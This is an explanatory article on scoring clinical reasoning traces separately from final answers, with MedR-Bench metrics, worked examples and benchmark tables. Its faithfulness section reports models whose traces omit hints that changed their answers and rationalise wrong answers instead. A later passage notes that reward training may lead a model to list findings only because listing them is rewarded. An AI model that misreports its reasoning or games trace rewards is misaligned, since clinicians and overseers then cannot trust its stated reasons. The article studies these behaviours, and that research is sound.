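# Scoring a reasoning model's trace against its final answer in clinical tasks

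## What a reasoning trace is and why it is scored apart from the answer

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or trace, and the test, diagnosis or treatment the model settles on is its final answer. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, a review of language models in medicine, give OpenAI's o1 series as the example. Users had already got similar text from older models by telling them to work step by step, and Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning4Sciences*, include both trained and prompted reasoning in their survey of reasoning models across the sciences.

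Suppose a 54-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with two days of breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. Her left calf is swollen, her heart rate is 112, and she had knee surgery three weeks ago. A doctor asks a model which test to order. The model writes that the surgery, swollen calf and fast heart rate together make a blood clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) likely, and that pneumonia could cause the same pain, though she has no fever or cough. It writes that a D-dimer blood test can rule out a clot in low-risk patients but would not settle the question here, because her risk is high and recent surgery raises the result anyway. It also notes that somebody should check her kidney function before she receives contrast dye. All of this reasoning is the trace. The model then gives its final answer, which is a CT scan of the arteries of the lungs.

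An evaluator who marks only the final answer gives this model full credit, and would do so even if its trace had contained the false statement that D-dimer is a test for pneumonia.

Evaluators who mark the trace mostly use some version of three scores defined by Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. Completeness is the share of the steps expected in a good trace that this trace covers. Efficiency is the share of the trace's steps that contribute to the decision rather than restating the record, repeating an earlier point or digressing. Factuality is the share of the judged steps that agree with medical knowledge or guidelines. If the model had never mentioned pneumonia, its completeness would be lower. Reciting the heart rate four times would lower its efficiency, and claiming that D-dimer rules out a clot in every patient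 would lower its factuality. The scores apply to the text as written and don't measure faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects what actually produced the answer.

What a good trace should contain depends on an account of how doctors reason. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the long-standing hypothetico-deductive model. In this model, the doctor forms hypotheses from the first findings, works out what should follow if each were true, picks tests that tell them apart, and then weighs the accumulated evidence to find the most probable diagnosis. For the woman with the swollen calf, the hypotheses are a clot and pneumonia, the scan is the test that tells them apart, and the doctor has to wait for its result before weighing the evidence.

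### The three clinical tasks

Studies of reasoning models in medicine often focus on choosing examinations, diagnosing, and planning treatment. Qiu and colleagues built MedR-Bench, a benchmark that covers all three tasks with 1,453 patient cases from published case reports.

In the examination task, the model gets the patient's history and physical findings but no test results, and must request tests. A second language model plays the patient and gives the result from the case report or replies that none is available. The model being evaluated gets either one round of requests or up to five. Qiu and colleagues then compare the tests it requested with those the patient's real doctors ordered. In the diagnosis task, the model names the disease, sometimes with only the results it requested and sometimes with every result in the report. In the treatment task, it receives the whole record, including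 the correct diagnosis, and proposes a plan.

Diagnosis is the easiest of the three to mark because the case report records whether the woman has a clot in her lung. The marker still has to recognise synonyms such as "pulmonary thromboembolism".

Her treatment has no single correct answer. Her doctors could start her on apixaban or rivaroxaban tablets, or begin with heparin injections, all of which are standard choices. The best option depends on her kidneys, her risk of bleeding after the operation, her other medicines, and her preferences. The case report records only the plan that one team chose, so a model's plan can differ from the reference and still be sound.

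Qiu and colleagues recognised this and marked diagnosis and treatment differently. For diagnosis, the language model GPT-4o checked whether the answer was equivalent to the recorded disease. For treatment, it gathered relevant medical information from a search engine, then judged the plan against both that information and the recorded treatment. The researchers checked the marking by hand on 100 sampled cases and found that GPT-4o had marked correctly 96% of the time for diagnosis and 84% for treatment.

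The five models tested date from late 2024 and early 2025 and have long since been overtaken. The highest score among them was about 90% on diagnosis with full information, but only about 31% on treatment. Marking errors cannot explain the whole drop, because even if all 16 errors in 100 had gone against the model, its true treatment score would be only about 47%. But the hand check tested whether GPT-4o had marked the plans accurately against the recorded treatment, not how many of the rejected plans another competent physician would have been willing to follow. Some unknown part of the gap may therefore come from using the recorded treatment as the reference.

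The same problem affects the choice of examinations, but less severely. The recorded list shows what the doctors ordered, which may include an unnecessary test and omit a reasonable one.

### How often the final answers are right

Microsoft announced the most prominent recent figures on 22 October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses what the company calls an orchestrator. According to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026), the orchestrator simulates a panel of clinical experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its working hypotheses as results arrive.

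*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the benchmark behind the figures. The system under test starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests, turn by turn, until it commits to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper program answers from the full text of the case and makes up a realistic result where the case has none. A judge program scores the final diagnosis against the true one on a five-point scale, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores for 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and for a set of more typical cases from emergency departments.

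Two other comparisons from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Satalkin, 2026) compared a clinical AI system called Doctorina, four general-purpose models and eight physicians on synthetic Polish-language primary care consultations. A team from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from 2024, on real emergency department charts. According to Hoodline (2026), the evaluators who scored the answers were blinded.

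| Cases | AI system | AI correct | Physicians correct | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 304 complex journal cases, simulated | MAI-DxO | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without | EconoTimes |
| Typical emergency cases, simulated | MAI-DxO | 80% | 47% | EconoTimes |
| 150 synthetic primary-care consultations | Doctorina | 82% | 57% | Satalkin |
| 76 real emergency charts, at triage | o1-preview | about 67% | about 55% and 50% (two physicians) | Hoodline |

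The rows can't be ranked against each other because the cases differ in difficulty and the rules for what counts as correct also differ. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists, and a simulation cannot show whether patients would do better. Still, the AI system had the better result in every row, usually by a wide margin. Adam Rodman, a senior co-author of the Boston study, said in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that reasoning models can diagnose at the highest levels of human performance.

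Treatment figures are scarcer and take a different form. Satalkin reports scores out of 100 for initial treatment, rather than marking each plan right or wrong. Doctorina scored 83.7 and the physicians scored 61.2.

### Reasons for scoring the trace as well

Clinicians score a model's reasoning even when its answers are good, much as medical teachers have long done with trainees. An examiner who hears the right diagnosis at the bedside still asks for the reasons behind it and marks them separately. One of the rubrics clinicians now apply to models, the 10-point R-IDEA, was first used to grade doctors' written notes.

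Recall is an additional concern with models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* points out that a model may reach the correct diagnosis from knowledge stored in its parameters, without using evidence from clinical guidelines or considering a full list of alternatives. *A roadmap for medical large language models* makes a similar argument about licensing exams, where a high score can reflect strong recall and overstate how well the model reasons about real patients. Ferdinan and colleagues cite a diagnostic study in which a model reached 95% accuracy while 68% of its logic was clinically incorrect.

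Benchmarks built from published cases are especially vulnerable to memorisation, because language models train on published text. Qiu and colleagues used only case reports that appeared after July 2024 to keep them out of the models' training data, but could not guarantee that this worked. Adding more old cases does not help, since a model may have memorised those too. Reading the trace might help reveal memorisation if the text jumps from the first symptom to a rare disease with no steps in between.

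Lucky answers are a weaker reason for scoring traces separately than they first appear, at least on benchmarks. A model that diagnoses a clot in every breathless patient after surgery will often be right, but it will lose marks over several hundred varied cases even if no one reads its traces. A single patient's case doesn't allow that check. The doctor treating the woman with the swollen calf needs to know whether the model considered pneumonia, and she can't learn that from the answer alone.

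The practical case for scoring traces is strongest when clinicians use them to check a model's suggestions. Sim and Chen argue that when a model gives its reasoning, clinicians can work out why its suggestion differs from their own. Ferdinan and colleagues report that clinical experts already read traces to make sure the model has not skipped an essential step, such as checking for contraindications before recommending a treatment, and to look for other diagnostic routes. If a trace shows that the model overlooked a patient's kidney disease, a doctor can reject the plan in seconds, whereas a doctor given only the name of a drug has to redo the work. A trace that is wrong or full of gaps is a poor basis for such a check, so someone has to measure the quality of traces before clinicians rely on them.

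Microsoft's benchmark measures some of the process as well as the outcome. It adds up the cost of the tests that a system orders, and Harsha Nori of Microsoft told Lapid that the team was also measuring "how judiciously and carefully" the system works through a case. But the scores cover only what the system did and concluded, so a system that ordered the right scan for a bad reason would lose no points.

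Final answers to multiple-choice medical questions also barely distinguish good models from one another now. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, told Lapid that AI now gets a "100% pass rate" on these questions. Results on open-ended tasks can be close too. In Satalkin's comparison, Claude Opus 5, Doctorina and Kimi K3 performed similarly on managing the patient. Hoodline reports that in the Boston study, the gap between the model and the physicians narrowed as the evaluators supplied more of the chart.

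MedR-Bench gives some idea of what trace scores add. With full information, its five models all scored between 84% and 90% on diagnostic accuracy. Qwen-QwQ and o3-mini were about one percentage point apart on accuracy, but their efficiency scores were 71% and 94%, respectively. Completeness scores differed less, with a range of only about eight points across the five models, compared with six for accuracy.

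Using harder cases partly solves the problem of easy tests. In the same benchmark, accuracy fell to between 64% and 72% when the models had to request the test results themselves in a single round. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark, MR-Bench, from hospital data and found a pronounced gap between exam performance and accuracy on real clinical decisions. Harder cases separate the models' scores again for as long as the cases stay hard, but they don't help a doctor decide whether to act on a particular recommendation.

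Traces are harder to score than multiple-choice answers. A multiple-choice answer needs only a key, but free text needs a judge, and Ren and colleagues warn that open-ended evaluations of this kind can vary with the person or system judging.

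## Choosing which text to score and what it can show

Before scoring a trace, an evaluator has to decide which of up to three texts to treat as the trace. The full thinking text is everything the model wrote before its answer. Some developers supply a summary of that text instead. The answer usually also contains an explanation, the sentences that justify the recommendation.

For the woman with the swollen calf, the full thinking text might run to several pages. It might begin with pneumonia, estimate her risk of a clot twice, suggest a D-dimer test, and then withdraw the suggestion because she has just had surgery. A summary might be four sentences long and leave out the D-dimer test. The explanation might say only that her surgery, calf and heart rate make a clot likely enough to go straight to a scan.

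These texts would earn different scores even though they come from the same model working on the same case. Completeness should be highest for the full text, because a summary can only lose steps. Efficiency should be higher for the summary, because it leaves out repetition. Factuality could be higher or lower for the summary, which may drop a false statement or misstate a true one. A fair comparison of two models therefore needs the same kind of text from both, which evaluators often can't get.

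### What the developers let an evaluator see

Developer documentation from Anthropic (*Thinking*), OpenAI (a guide to reasoning models), Google (*Gemini thinking*) and DeepSeek (*Thinking Mode*) describes what each company's models return. Only DeepSeek returns the thinking text itself.

| Developer | Models | Full thinking text | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Never | On request |
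| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Never | On request |
| Google | Gemini | No | On request, sometimes empty |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, beside the answer | Not needed |

Google's newest models appear to follow the same rule as its older ones. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes summaries as available for Gemini 2.5 and all newer models, and Google Cloud lists Gemini 4 Argon among its models with adjustable thinking.

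The summaries of Claude's reasoning are written by a different model from the one under test, so if a step is missing, the summariser may have left it out. Evaluators can't rely on asking Claude to copy its reasoning into the answer, because Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models may refuse. A request for the kind of justification a doctor would write in the notes is probably less likely to be refused, but it produces an explanation rather than the thinking text.

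OpenAI offers different levels of summary for different models, so even two models from the same company may not be comparable. It does report how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used for reasoning, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The evaluator can use this number to estimate how much text a summary has replaced.

Some traces will be missing. Google Cloud warns that a model may answer without thinking even when thinking is switched on, and Claude models can also skip thinking on simple requests. The evaluator should decide in advance how to handle these cases. A score of zero would penalize a model for answering an easy question directly, while excluding the question would bias the average towards harder ones.

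Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid the problem because the evaluator's own computer produces all the text. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning. The cancer benchmark OncoRounds excluded models that supplied only summaries of their reasoning. That rule would leave only DeepSeek in the table above.

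Evaluators with full access must also choose where the trace stops and the answer begins. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues, 2026) adapted Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B to diagnose mothers and children, and tested it on 434 short case descriptions in 217 pairs. The cases in each pair are similar but differ in details that point to different diagnoses, and the model gets credit only if it diagnoses both correctly.

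In 94 of the 434 cases, the model did not give a usable answer within its 3,000-token limit. A fixed set of text-matching rules found a diagnosis already named in 75 of those 94 traces. When Adewuyi and colleagues made the model finish, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of the 75.

The model got 45% of pairs right when evaluators counted only answers given within the token limit, 59% when they also accepted diagnoses found in the unfinished traces, and 64% when they let the model finish. A study that sets a token limit should report which of these approaches it used. The limit can also lower a trace's completeness score by cutting the trace off before the model reaches the remaining steps.

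### A comparison of mismatched texts

Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Above Its Weight*, compared two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, on 20 questions about pancreatic cancer. They wrote the questions using American treatment guidelines and told both models to answer briefly. Two pancreatic surgeons rated the answers. Two other physicians, with expertise in generative AI, rated the reasoning for logical coherence and for how well it avoided or corrected errors. All the scales ran from 1 to 5.

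| Measure | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the answer (median) | 5 | 5 | 0.527 |
| Safety of the answer (median) | 5 | 5 | 0.285 |
| Comprehensiveness of the answer (median) | 4.5 | 5 | 0.015 |
| Logical coherence of the reasoning (median) | 4 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| Error handling in the reasoning (median) | 4 | 5 | below 0.001 |
| Full marks on both reasoning scales | 1 of 20 (5%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | not given |

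At face value, the two models answer equally well and DeepSeek-R1 reasons much better. But the raters probably read different kinds of text.

Li and colleagues say only that the raters saw "CoT outputs" (CoT stands for chain of thought). They put the questions to both models through the public chat websites in February 2025. They note that DeepSeek-R1 showed users its intermediate steps, while OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and displayed a filtered version written by a second model. The raters therefore almost certainly compared DeepSeek-R1's full thinking text with a summary of o1's.

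The coherence scale would penalise a summary, because a trace drops to 3 if the reader has to infer missing steps, and summaries leave out steps. This doesn't explain the gap in error handling as well, since a summary that omits both a mistake and its correction should look cleaner. The rating set-up may have contributed. The physicians who rated the reasoning saw neither the questions nor the answers, so they had to work out the problem from the trace alone, which is easier with a long text that restates the question than with a short one that doesn't.

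The raters didn't know which model had written which text, but they could probably tell the two kinds apart by length and style. They agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.62. High agreement wouldn't remove the bias, because both raters read the same mismatched texts.

The gap has other possible explanations. Li and colleagues name the filtering of o1's reasoning as one cause, and they also point out that DeepSeek trained its model on examples chosen to be readable. DeepSeek-R1 may also have reasoned better than o1. The study can't separate these explanations, and its sample of 20 questions is small.

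The mismatch also undermines the study's suggestion that language models may reason in ways that never appear as readable steps. Li and colleagues base this on their observation that o1 occasionally gave accurate answers without a coherent reasoning process. They may be right, but the links the raters found missing could have been in o1's raw text, which the raters could not read.

The researchers could have made a better comparison by having a language model summarise DeepSeek-R1's thinking text and comparing that summary with the other model's. If they had also scored DeepSeek-R1's full text, the difference between its two scores would have shown how many marks a model loses when its thinking is summarised. It would have been even simpler to ask both models for a written justification of the same length.

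MedR-Bench may have a similar problem. Qwen-QwQ scored far below o3-mini on efficiency. Qwen-QwQ is an open-weight model that shows its full thinking text, whereas OpenAI doesn't release o3-mini's. At least part of the gap may therefore come from comparing tidied text from o3-mini with raw text from Qwen-QwQ.

### How researchers test faithfulness

An evaluator can't tell whether a model's thinking text is faithful by reading it, even in full. One of the pancreatic cancer questions asked about giving the same chemotherapy again after the cancer had returned. DeepSeek-R1 recognised that a recurrence more than six months after treatment might still respond to the original drugs, but then advised against using them, contrary to the guideline. The model may have weighed the six-month point and misjudged it, or the point may never have affected the recommendation, and the text would be the same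 in either case.

To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers change something and see whether the answer changes. One method is to ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it. For the woman with the swollen calf, the tester could add a line saying that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the model now recommends a chest X-ray instead of the scan, and its trace mentions only her pain and breathlessness, the trace has left out the real reason.

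Turpin and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before reasoning models existed. They prompted GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to explain their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was option A, and in another, the user suggested an answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The explanations almost never mentioned the biases and instead gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

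Another method is to alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with filler, and had the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same when half the reasoning is gone, the missing half probably wasn't needed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning on some tasks and mostly ignored it on others. Larger and more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks.

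Tampering is harder to interpret than planting hints, because a model that gives the right answer despite an inserted mistake may have ignored its trace, or may have used the trace and detected the mistake. Planting hints tests only one influence on the answer, so a trace that includes the hint's influence could still be wrong about everything else.

Chen and colleagues applied the hint method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's traces did so 39% of the time. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the rate at first, but it then levelled off.

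DeepSeek-R1's traces omitted the hint in about six cases out of ten, yet Li and colleagues' raters gave the same model's reasoning full marks on 15 of 20 questions. The two studies used different questions, and the models are now old, but the contrast suggests that a trace can look excellent to a reader and still leave out something that decided the answer.

Outsiders can't properly repeat these tests on today's leading closed models. To tamper with a trace, a tester has to edit the thinking text and send it back to the model. But Anthropic requires users to return thinking blocks unchanged and ignores any text they write into an empty one, and OpenAI provides the reasoning only in encrypted form. The hint test still works on a summary, but if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the summariser may have removed it. Asking the model what influenced it is also unreliable. Jiang, Ibrahim and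 Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which models often wrongly predicted how changing the prompt would alter their answers.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a proper test in medicine would change the clinical evidence or the content of the reasoning and observe what happens to the output. Adewuyi and colleagues did part of this by using paired cases with different evidence. Their model got 64% of pairs right when it could think and then finish its answer, compared with 53% when they switched its thinking off. Producing the thinking text seems to have helped, but the comparison doesn't show that the stated reasons made the difference, and they did not set out to test that.

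Their finding that the finished answers usually matched the diagnosis in the unfinished trace is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that settled on a diagnosis immediately and then wrote a trace to justify it would show the same match. They distinguish their method of reading what a saved trace already contains from interventions like that of Lanham and colleagues.

### What a score can claim

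Jiang and colleagues use the term "expressed clinical reasoning" for what these scores measure, which is the quality of the information use, justification and proposed decisions that a reader can observe in a response to a particular case and prompt. A score is a judgement of that response, not direct evidence of how the model works internally, its general clinical competence or any benefit to patients.

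On this reading, the pancreatic cancer study supports the claim that, on 20 questions in February 2025, raters gave higher ratings to the reasoning displayed on DeepSeek's website than to that displayed on OpenAI's. This matters to a doctor choosing between the two websites, who will see the same kinds of text as the raters did, but it doesn't establish which model reasons better.

Other researchers can check a claim like this only if the study reports the kind of text the raters read, the model version, the date, the prompt, any summary setting, and the number of missing traces.

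Training can weaken even the narrow claim. Adewuyi and colleagues rewarded their model for covering the relevant findings and treatment, and the thinking text could count towards those rewards. A model trained this way may learn to list findings because listing them is rewarded, which would raise its completeness score whether or not it used those findings in the diagnosis.

An unfaithful trace can still be worth scoring, because doctors read it and act on it. If a trace contains the false claim that a D-dimer test rules out a clot in every patient, a doctor who believes it may send home a patient who has one. The claim is dangerous whether or not it influenced the model's recommendation. Likewise, a correct warning about a patient's kidneys is useful even if it did not affect the recommendation.

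Errors in a trace are a stronger reason to distrust the model than their absence is to trust it. Suppose the model recommends antibiotics because a senior colleague's note mentions pneumonia, but its trace cites only the woman's pain and breathlessness. Every statement about her could be accurate, and the trace would then score well on factuality. A completeness score would reveal the problem only if the reference reasoning includes the swollen calf or the surgery. Her hospital would have to add such notes to many test cases to learn how easily they influence the model before any doctor relied on it.

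## Dividing a trace into steps and calculating the three scores

After choosing a text, evaluators have to divide it into steps, because efficiency, factuality and completeness are all fractions based on step counts. In MedR-Bench, Qiu and colleagues do the counting with a program they call the Reasoning Evaluator. It sends each trace to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, with a series of short instructions, and adds up the replies.

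Each model under test divides its own trace into steps. Qiu and colleagues told every model to put each logical step in its own numbered paragraph and set no limit on the number of steps. They therefore scored a justification that the model wrote on request as part of its answer, which makes the five models more comparable than if they had scored raw thinking from some and summaries from others. But Qwen-QwQ doesn't mark where its thinking ends and its answer begins, so its scored steps may include some unedited thinking that lowered its efficiency score.

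### Labelling, checking and matching

GPT-4o first labels every step. It sees the step, all the earlier steps, the patient's record and the goal of the reasoning, and picks one of four labels:

- Citation: the step only restates the patient's record.
- Repetition: the step restates a conclusion from an earlier step.
- Redundancy: the step adds something new that doesn't help to reach the answer.
- Reasoning: the step adds information, an inference or a possibility that moves towards the answer.

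Only steps with the reasoning label count as effective. If a step fits more than one label, GPT-4o has to choose one based on what the step contributes to the goal.

GPT-4o then checks the effective steps against the web. For each step, it writes search keywords, the program fetches the top three pages from a search engine, and GPT-4o summarises them. It then labels the step correct or wrong, or requests another search if it is unsure. Its instructions are to base the verdict on the patient's record and its own medical knowledge as well as the web pages.

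The last stage compares the trace with the reference reasoning, which comes from the published case report. GPT-4o divides the reference into at most ten steps with one conclusion each, counting the final diagnosis or plan as a step. It then answers yes or no to whether the trace contains each reference step. The instructions are lenient, so GPT-4o can answer yes even if a step in the trace is only related to the reference step.

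### The formulas and their denominators

Suppose a trace has N steps. E of them are effective, and C of those effective steps are also correct. The reference has M steps, and the trace contains F of them. The scores are:

- Efficiency = E ÷ N
- Factuality = C ÷ E
- Completeness = F ÷ M

The denominator of the efficiency score is the total number of steps in the trace, regardless of their length, so a repeated step of one line lowers the score as much as one that fills a page.

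The denominator of factuality includes only the effective steps. If the model wrote a digression containing a false claim about D-dimer, GPT-4o would label the digression redundant and never check the claim, so factuality would stay the same. Factuality is also undefined for a trace with no effective steps. An evaluator who wants the share of all steps that are both effective and correct can multiply efficiency by factuality, which gives C ÷ N.

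The denominator of the completeness score comes from the reference, so it doesn't grow with the length of the trace. Extra text can add matches but can't lower the score, which favours long traces. The order of the steps doesn't affect completeness.

Other benchmarks use the same names for different measures. *M3CoTBench* (2026), which tests models on medical images, measures the share of the model's steps that are correct and the share of reference steps that it covers, much as MedR-Bench does. But it defines efficiency as correct steps per unit of time, so running a model on faster hardware could raise its efficiency score on M3CoTBench but not on MedR-Bench.

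### A worked example

Here is an invented ten-step trace for the woman with the swollen calf. Its final answer, a CT scan of the lung arteries, is correct.

| Step | Text | Label | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | She is 54 and has had two days of breathlessness, with pain on breathing in. | Citation | Not checked |
| 2 | Her heart rate is 112, her left calf is swollen, and she had knee surgery three weeks ago. | Citation | Not checked |
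| 3 | Together, the surgery, calf and heart rate make a clot in the lung likely. | Reasoning | Yes |
| 4 | Pneumonia could cause the same pain, but she has no fever or cough. | Reasoning | Yes |
| 5 | A D-dimer test would not settle the question, because her risk is high. | Reasoning | Yes |
| 6 | So a clot is likely. | Repetition | Not checked |
| 7 | Many people have knee surgery in their fifties. | Redundancy | Not checked |
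| 8 | A chest X-ray shows most clots in the lung, but a CT scan shows them more clearly. | Reasoning | No |
| 9 | A CT scan of the lung arteries can confirm or rule out a clot, so she should have one now. | Reasoning | Yes |
| 10 | Someone should check her kidney function before she receives contrast dye. | Reasoning | Yes |

Six of the ten steps are effective, so efficiency is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.60. Step 8 is wrong because a chest X-ray doesn't normally show the clot itself. The other five effective steps are correct, so factuality is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83.

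Suppose an expert has written five reference steps for this case:

1. The surgery, calf and heart rate point to a clot.
2. Pneumonia is less likely without fever or cough.
3. Her risk is too high for a D-dimer test to rule out a clot.
4. A heart attack is possible and calls for an electrocardiogram.
5. Doctors should consider starting a blood thinner before the scan result arrives.

The trace contains the first three, so completeness is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60.

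### Dividing the same text differently

If the model had left out two paragraph breaks, steps 1 and 2 would have formed a single step, and so would steps 6 and 7. The words of the trace would be the same, but it would have eight steps, two of them ineffective, and efficiency would rise to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

The model could do even better by joining each ineffective passage to the useful step that follows it. Steps 1 to 3 would become one paragraph in which the model recites the record and then infers a clot. Because GPT-4o has to label a mixed step by its contribution, it would probably label this one as reasoning. The model could merge steps 6 to 8 in the same way.

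| Division of the same text | Steps | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 10 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Ineffective steps merged in pairs | 8 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Ineffective steps attached to the next useful step | 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Only steps 8 and 9 merged | 9 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The last row shows that merging can also lower scores. Steps 8 and 9 are both effective, so merging them reduces the count of effective steps by one. The false claim about X-rays also makes the whole merged step count as wrong, including the half that is true.

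Completeness depends on how the reference is divided into steps, not on how the trace is divided. If the expert had written the two missing steps as one, completeness would be 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75.

One MedR-Bench case shows both effects. The patient is a 68-year-old man with a rare form of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome that makes his skin extremely fragile. Qiu and colleagues scored two texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote about his treatment. The justification in its answer had five steps, all effective, so its efficiency was 1. Its thinking text had nine steps and an efficiency of 0.89, because the first step only summarised the record. The thinking text would probably have scored 1 as well if DeepSeek-R1 had joined that summary to its second paragraph.

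The reference for this man has seven steps, and the five-step justification missed four of them. Two of the four are aims of treatment, one to address complications affecting his skin, joints and heart, and the other to improve his physical function and prevent those complications. GPT-4o could reasonably have written these two aims as one step, which would have raised completeness from 3 ÷ 7 (0.43) to 3 ÷ 6 (0.50) with no change to DeepSeek-R1's text.

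In MedR-Bench, GPT-4o divides the references by a written rule, while each model divides its own trace without a set rule. A fairer comparison would apply one rule to both, such as one claim per step, and report each model's average number of steps. Otherwise, a model that writes long paragraphs can look more efficient than one that writes short ones.

### How Qiu and colleagues built the cases

Qiu and colleagues started with 3,817 case reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. GPT-4o discarded those that weren't mainly about diagnosis or treatment and rewrote the rest in a fixed format, with a patient summary, the reasoning, and the diagnosis or treatment. The reasoning came from the discussion sections, where doctors explain how they reached their conclusions.

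Of the resulting 1,453 cases, 957 are for diagnosis and 496 are for treatment, and 656 of the total involve rare diseases. The examination task reuses the diagnosis cases.

GPT-4o therefore rewrote the cases, played the patient, divided the references and marked the traces. If it had left an important argument out of a reference, no later stage would have restored it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic rewriting may have introduced errors.

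Four evaluators checked 100 sampled cases for each of the Reasoning Evaluator's three judgements. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time about whether a step was effective, 99% about whether it was factual, and 90% about whether the trace contained a reference step. For most of these models, a judge that called every step effective would have been right more than 90% of the time, so the 98% figure is less impressive than it looks. The evaluators checked the labels but not the division into steps, so their results don't show the effect of a missing paragraph break.

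The 90% figure for matching matters most when comparing models. If the matching errors mostly raised one model's completeness score and lowered another's, they could create a gap of several points, about as large as the gaps the study found.

### Scores for requesting tests

For the examination task, precision and recall take the place of accuracy. Precision is the share of the requested tests that the patient's doctors also ordered, and recall is the share of the doctors' tests that the model requested. There is no completeness score, because case reports rarely record why doctors chose each test. The figures below are percentages for a single round of requests.

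| Model | Precision | Recall | Efficiency | Factuality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 33.8 | 38.5 | 95.2 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 22.8 | 43.1 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5 | 43.6 | 98.6 | 96.8 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 24.4 | 39.9 | 86.5 | 94.9 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 90.7 | 96.9 |

At least 94% of the checked steps were factual for every model, but no model requested even half of the tests the doctors had ordered. Gemini had the highest factuality and the lowest precision. Allowing up to five rounds didn't noticeably improve recall, partly because the models repeatedly requested results they already had or that the simulated patient had said were unavailable.

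How GPT-4o groups the requests also affects these figures. In one case, a three-week-old girl had vomiting, lethargy and darkening skin. DeepSeek-R1 asked for seven blood measurements on one line, and GPT-4o counted them as a single request, but it counted o3-mini's similar list as four. Both models had a precision of 0.5, but the two figures were calculated using different kinds of unit. Both models also correctly diagnosed a rare adrenal disorder, although DeepSeek-R1's recall was 0.8 and o3-mini's was 0.4.

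### Scores for diagnosis

Each cell in the next table gives two percentages. The first is for models that received the full record, and the second is for models that had to request the results in a single round.

| Model | Accuracy | Efficiency | Factuality | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 83.9 / 65.0 | 94.3 / 91.6 | 94.9 / 83.2 | 75.4 / 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 86.8 / 68.6 | 95.9 / 83.8 | 98.2 / 87.2 | 83.3 / 54.5 |
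| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 / 71.8 | 97.2 / 95.9 | 95.0 / 87.2 | 78.3 / 54.9 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 85.1 / 63.7 | 71.2 / 77.0 | 84.0 / 88.1 | 80.0 / 66.9 |
| Baichuan-M1 | 84.4 / 66.8 | 92.8 / 82.9 | 96.8 / 88.6 | 75.1 / 53.4 |

With the full record, the three most accurate models also had the three highest completeness scores. Efficiency and factuality didn't follow accuracy in the same way, since Qwen-QwQ was third on accuracy but last on both other scores.

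When the models had to find the results themselves, accuracy and completeness fell for all five. Factuality fell for every model except Qwen-QwQ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that missing results make models more likely to invent facts.

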